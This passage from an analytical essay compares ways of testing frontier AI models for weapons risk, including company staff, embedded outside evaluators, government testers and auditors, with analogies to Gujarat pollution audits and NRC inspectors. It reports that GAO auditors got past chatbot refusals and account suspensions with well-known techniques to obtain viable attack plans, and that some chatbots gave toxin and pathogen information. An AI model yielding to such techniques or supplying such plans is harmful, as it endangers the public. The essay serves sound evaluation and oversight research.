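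Staff specialists have the same conflict more strongly, because the developer pays their whole income and may give them shares, but readers know whom they work for. A hidden bias does more damage in an outside evaluator, because the evaluator's name gives a finding extra credibility.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have measured this bias in another industry. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year test of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

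Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so factories no longer chose their own. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so a factory couldn't reward a favourable report. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites soon after the auditor had left. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Factories under the new system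 also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the usual variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The main lesson for AI is that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit that looks respectable on paper, though the size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over. Gujarat's auditors had little public reputation to protect, whereas SecureBio and METR publish under their own names and would lose most of their value if someone caught them slanting a result. Gujarat's auditors could also simply write down a false number. AI evaluators can leave out a result more easily than they can invent one, because the developer can rerun many of their tests and would notice a false result.

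The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, and the two readings should roughly agree. A second team could check a model's refusals in a similar way by rerunning a random fifth of the prompts on the same version of the model. It couldn't check a virologist's opinion that an answer would save a novice three months, because there is no true figure to compare it with. It could only ask another virologist, and two honest experts may disagree.

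Random assignment needs a large supply of auditors. If an official drew lots between three biosecurity organisations, the same ones would come up repeatedly. A team new to a developer's systems might also spend half of an eight-day test learning to use them. The central fund would be easier to set up and resembles Tech Policy Press' proposal for a common fund. The trial can't show how well a fund would work alone, because the researchers introduced it together with the other changes.

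Gujarat's regulator could also punish or even close factories, which gave owners a reason to clean up once readings were reported honestly. An honest evaluation of an AI model would have less effect if nobody who read it could affect the model's release.

### Whistleblowers, audits and the European code

Lawmakers have started to limit the developer's discretion. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from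 a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a CBRN weapon among the possible causes.

The act covers employees, so it would probably protect a staff virologist but probably not Relman, who was an outside tester. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with power to investigate, but not to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. An employee who takes a concern to METR would have to rely on the developer's permission or on some other law.

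Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, update the person who made the report every month, and brief their officers and directors at least once a quarter. But SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before OpenAI released it, so a warning sent through this channel on the first day could have reached the directors after the release. The act doesn't require a developer to delay a release while it investigates.

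Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are too infrequent to settle an argument about a particular model, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra within about eight months of 2026. But an auditor could pick ten past releases and check whether specialists objected, who overruled them and the reasons given. If developers choose and pay these auditors, as companies normally do, regulators would be wise to repeat some of the checks themselves.

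Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test for biological risks. A developer that relies on it must take the extra uncertainty into account when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

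After release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities. The developer still chooses the evaluator and decides whether to release the model. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and lets the European Commission test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. An expert ignored by a developer can therefore at least complain to the Commission.

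Much of this law depends on documents that the companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses CBRN and other risks, and OpenAI uses it to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and the European code. A regulator can check whether OpenAI followed its own procedure, but that does not help the biologists if the procedure lets an executive overrule them.

### Evaluators inside the developer

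In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists such evaluators among five elements of a possible federal law, which also include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of AI development.

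An evaluator with such access could follow a warning through the company. In the earlier example, it could have seen the virologist's six bad answers as well as the average score the manager passed on. It could also have asked why GPT-5's rating changed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

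Anthropic began giving METR inside access in October 2026. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has the biological expertise to judge a virologist's objection.

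OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. All four organisations are studying how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, and none of the projects is about help with weapons.

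The terms are also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

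Suppose the virologist tells someone from Apollo Research that managers ignored the six answers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that would apply. Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for something to be removed just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would learn less than the evaluator knows, but these terms allow more disclosure than Relman's contract did.

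Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a gap in the safeguards, because an attacker could exploit it. It makes less sense for a complaint that an executive overruled a specialist, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of revocable access is harder to answer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months,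 so it can probably afford to stop working with a developer, but it would then lose its access.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. It has traditionally moved them after seven years at most to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff must not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

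| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The NRC |
| Length of stay | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it | Four months | Up to seven years |
| Access | Like an employee's, by agreement | Agreed material and approved staff | Like an employee's, by law |
| Who controls publication | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo Research, but OpenAI can request redactions | The NRC |
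| Who can stop the activity | Anthropic | OpenAI | The NRC as well as the owner |

The plants pay for most of this through industry fees, which fund most of the NRC's budget. But an owner can't choose a more lenient inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. The arrangement resembles the central fund in Gujarat, backed by a regulator.

An inspector who finds a fault reports it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether to order the plant to shut down. Superiors can overrule a regulator's experts too. In autumn 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracking at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had been growing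 for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

AI evaluators would find it harder than nuclear inspectors to back up an objection. A nuclear plant's licence sets measurable limits, so an inspector can point to a leak rate and the rule it breaks. No public body has set a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a weapon, so an evaluator who objects to a release has only an opinion to set against the developer's.

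Some members of Congress want to move AI closer to the nuclear model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards for models and let the commerce secretary block a release. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster and has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If each company picks and pays its own auditors, it would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

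The power to block a release also does little if the evaluators can't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to a different proposal, noting that the US testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under that proposal, the centre would have to examine every frontier model before release but couldn't block one, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The centre's current budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 35 weapons specialists at the top of Anthropic's advertised salary range for weapons policy posts, with nothing left for computers or other staff.

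## What each arrangement has found and missed

Companies and their testers usually argue about a model's answers in private. In April 2026, however, scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations that worried them, and the newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. The companies defended their products, so staff and outsiders publicly disagreed about some of the same answers.

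Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A scientist who feared reprisals and asked not to be named supplied another from Google's Deep Research tool.

| What the chatbot did | A scientist's judgement | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini ranked five pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle industry | Esvelt offered it as an example of scientific rigour combined with strategy | Google's biology experts found the information public and not harmful |
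| Claude gave a recipe for a toxin to sterilise rodents | Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily | Anthropic said plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act |
| ChatGPT modelled how pollen would spread over a large city, after warning that such help was easy to misuse | Jens Kuhn thought logistical advice of this kind could help skilled biologists refine an attack | OpenAI said it didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm |
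| Deep Research wrote 8,000 words on making a virus | The unnamed scientist found errors but thought it could still help an attacker significantly | Google said its newest models no longer answer this request |

Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also read the conversations and called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic".

### Public, correct or useful

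These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because people were answering different questions. Google's experts considered whether the information was public, and Hanke considered whether a plan would work. Kuhn, a biological weapons specialist who used to work in a high-security American laboratory, considered who would benefit. An answer can be public, correct and useless to a novice, but still save a trained scientist some time.

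In the argument over the toxin, for example, Esvelt's claim was about biologists. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that a chatbot's text falls far short of what a person would need to act. But a biologist already has much of the rest, including training and perhaps a laboratory. Both could be right, Sanderford about most of Claude's users and Esvelt about his colleagues. It is also unclear whether the recipe would work.

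Kuhn thought that for experienced people the main difficulty is often "not necessarily making the virus but turning it into a weapon". If so, a company that asks its experts only whether a novice could grow a virus will underrate the danger of advice about delivery. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, was more sceptical about amateurs. He compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch, which a hobbyist couldn't do. But he was also concerned about what experienced people might do with AI.

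The companies' weakest defence seems to be that the information is already public. Indian police arrested a physician accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for a terrorist attack, and an investigator told the newspaper that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had asked for information already online. That may well be true, but ChatGPT could still have made the information easier to find or understand.

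The transcripts are still weak evidence of how often chatbots give dangerous help. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and nobody reported how many harmless ones they left out. Esvelt also withheld some that he considered too dangerous to publish, so readers may have seen the milder examples. His consulting gave him some knowledge of how two of the companies work and a financial reason to go easy on them, which he evidently resisted. He had also warned about synthetic biology for years and has a reputation to defend. The companies' staff had a more obvious interest in finding their own products safe.

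Esvelt argues for bringing in more experts because companies can't fix a danger that no expert has warned them about. Google said that its newest models refuse the more serious requests, but according to a new report the newspaper cited, its latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

### GAO's covert tests

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) gives a better idea of how useful public information is once a chatbot has organised it. In spring 2026 the auditors randomly assigned two of the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO considered usable.

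Every platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the auditors got past them with well-known techniques.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It also asked experts which parts it could safely check. The judgment that the plans were "viable" therefore rests partly on expert opinion, as it did with the transcripts, but the bomb squad commander had no stake in an AI product and was judging explosives, his or her specialty.

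GAO accepted that the information wasn't new, but said the platforms turned it into plans within hours, rather than the weeks or months the work would otherwise take. That is a reason to think public information can be dangerous. The comparison would be stronger if a second team had tried to write the same plans with only a search engine, as one group did in the Amazon study. GAO also acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

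The auditors ran the test once on each of the four platforms and succeeded every time. The sample is small but still informative. If people with the auditors' skills had less than a 47% chance of success at each attempt, they would succeed all four times less than 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test can't show which company has the best safeguards, because the scenarios differed between platforms and GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

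Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO released the report in November, about seven months after the tests, and gave no results for newer models, so the report does not show whether those improvements are real.

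GAO may have found these gaps because it looked where the companies' own specialists mostly did not. Several of the companies already had both staff and outside testers working on misuse, but much of that work concerned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and an attack on the grid falls outside most of those specialists' jobs. The auditors also tested the whole finished product, including account suspensions, whereas SecureBio's scientists worked on GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off.

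### Expert forecasts against a laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues measured what a person could do with a chatbot's advice in their trial of 153 novices, which neither the scientists nor GAO did.

From June to August 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician had randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the second group. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

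The participants then worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from, because couriers mixed the samples and labelled them only with codes.

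Four people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

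The trial also gives a rare check on expert judgement. In a companion study, subject specialists and people with good forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed it, but only four did. The forecasters underestimated how hard the laboratory work is.

They may still have been right about AI. They expected it to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's main result is compatible with anything from 0.24 to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore doesn't prove that chatbots don't help.

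Users' impressions were no more reliable than forecasts. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors.

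The trial began with models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The models had no safety classifiers running, so blocking by classifiers can't explain the low success rate. But participants with today's models might do much better, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

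The trial doesn't contradict Kuhn or Palacios, because everyone in it was a novice. It doesn't contradict David Relman either, because it didn't test how cunningly a chatbot could plan an attack. Relman tested his chatbot that same summer, under the contract that stops him from naming it, and its cunning in planning an attack shook him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head.

The AI industry helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also registered their methods in advance, which would have made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the funders.

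### Who tested recent models

The table draws on the companies' system cards, their other statements and outside testers' accounts, so it may omit work that a company didn't publicise. It groups paid experts with staff because the companies don't always separate them.

| Developer | Tests run by the company, with staff or paid experts | Tests run by outside organisations | Tests run by governments |
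|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2) | Automated biology tests, red teaming, and 16-hour exercises with expert teams | Outside adversarial testing of the earlier Fable 5, subjects not given | The US centre and the UK institute helped test earlier models; the NNSA helped with nuclear risks |
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments | SecureBio on virology and refusals; Sequitur Research on simulated laboratory work | The US centre can test unreleased models; subjects not given |
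| Google (Gemini) | Biology experts reviewed the newspaper's transcripts | SecureBio on refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro, after release | The US centre can test unreleased models; subjects not given |

Government testing is the hardest arrangement to assess. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the US testing programme after OpenAI and Anthropic. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the companies agreed to supply models with limited guardrails or none, but that the government's testing group hadn't disclosed which tests it would use. A government could have found or missed a serious weakness without the public knowing. Even in the nuclear project, outsiders know little beyond the classifier's scores on invented prompts.

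Outside testing isn't always well documented either. An Anthropic manager told Axios that Fable 5 had gone through internal evaluations, internal red teaming and external adversarial testing (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). "External adversarial testing" could mean a serious attempt to get biological help from the model or a few hours of testing for something else.

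Anthropic has published more about its exercises with experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November results. Teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two projects, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from an estimate of 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

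Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the teams more than seven times as fast. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and producing a plan faster is limited help if the plan probably won't work. The participants' own estimates also warrant some caution, because people's views of AI shifted during the novice trial.

The experts found weaknesses that a simple score would have hidden. Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the experts who assessed the previous model mostly thought it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some rated it a "knowledgeable specialist", but none thought it was a world-leading expert.

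Anthropic decided that neither model had crossed its threshold for helping to make novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that the exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also criticises several companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. As far as MCNAIR could tell, Anthropic hadn't introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May, which leaves a good deal to the judgement of the people doing and grading the exercises.

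Company staff can reach a similar view to outside critics when both consider the same kind of user. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to Kuhn's worry about skilled biologists, although Anthropic was assessing a newer model than those in the transcripts.

### Why these cases can't rank the arrangements

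SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers and found that one of them refused just 2.1% of requests in a DNA-screening test. GAO, which had access only to the public products, found that an ordinary user could get past the safeguards. Each group might have found what the other did if it had had the same access.

The published record also overstates how much outsiders find compared with staff. Suppose an unreleased model has 100 dangerous weaknesses. The staff find and fix 90 without telling anyone, and a newspaper's experts then find five of the remaining ten. The public hears about five successes for outsiders and none for staff, even though the staff found 90% of the weaknesses present when they looked and the outsiders found 50%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the staff had already removed the easy cases and left the outsiders a harder job.

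The public learns of staff successes mainly when the company chooses to disclose them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. Only someone with access to user conversations was likely to discover this. It is unclear how many similar users went unnoticed.

There is also no agreed list of right answers. When Esvelt and Sanderford disagree about a recipe, either staff may have missed a danger or an outsider may have raised a false alarm. Testing the recipe would show which, but nobody should test it.

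### A blinded comparison

A fair comparison would give every group the same model, with weaknesses planted in advance. An independent organiser could train the model to answer questions on 20 subjects that it should refuse to discuss, and would then know exactly what there was to find. The subjects should be harmless stand-ins, such as restricted facts about an invented chemical plant, so that a leak would do no damage.

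It could then recruit 60 specialists and randomly divide them among the four arrangements, with five teams of three in each. Without random assignment, the best team might win only because it had the best people. Each team would get 40 hours. The staff group would have the company's tools and a sample of invented user conversations, while the outside experts would get only the model. The independent evaluators would bring their own tests. The government group would receive some invented secrets that it could use in its questions but not reveal in its report.

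A separate panel would grade the reports without knowing which group had written them. It would count false alarms as well as planted weaknesses, since a team could otherwise win by calling everything dangerous. The teams would know which arrangement they were in, just as Hong's participants knew whether they had AI.

With 20 planted weaknesses and five teams per arrangement, each arrangement would have 100 chances to find a weakness. That is about enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an arrangement that finds 70% of them and one that finds 50%. The study would need more teams if some were much better than others in the same arrangement. Using a single team from each arrangement would be nearly useless, because finding 14 weaknesses against 10 could easily be luck.

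The organiser could also estimate how many unplanted weaknesses everyone had missed. If one team found 40, another found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the second team would have caught half of the first team's discoveries. If its 30 finds were also about half of all the weaknesses, the total would be about 60. Together the teams would have found 50, so they would have missed about ten. The number missed would probably be higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

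Another part of the study could compare how staff and outsiders grade the same 200 answers, without telling them which model wrote each answer or who chose it. They would judge separately whether the information in each answer was already public, whether it was correct, and how much it would help a novice and a trained scientist. For a few harmless procedures, a laboratory trial could then check who was right. If the newspaper's experts and the companies had graded answers this way, it would be much clearer where they really disagreed.

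In a week-long study, a specialist's memory of earlier models would help little, and nobody would fear for their career. But the organiser could imitate one conflict of interest by telling half of the outside teams that the developer would decide whether to hire them again. If those teams reported fewer weaknesses, how they were paid would be part of the explanation, as it was for the auditors in Gujarat.

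Most GPT-4 testers earned $100 an hour. At that rate, the specialists' time for the main test would cost $240,000, less than Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for a weapons policy post. Finding 60 specialists would be harder than paying them, since by MCNAIR's estimate the key evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have relied on fewer than ten.
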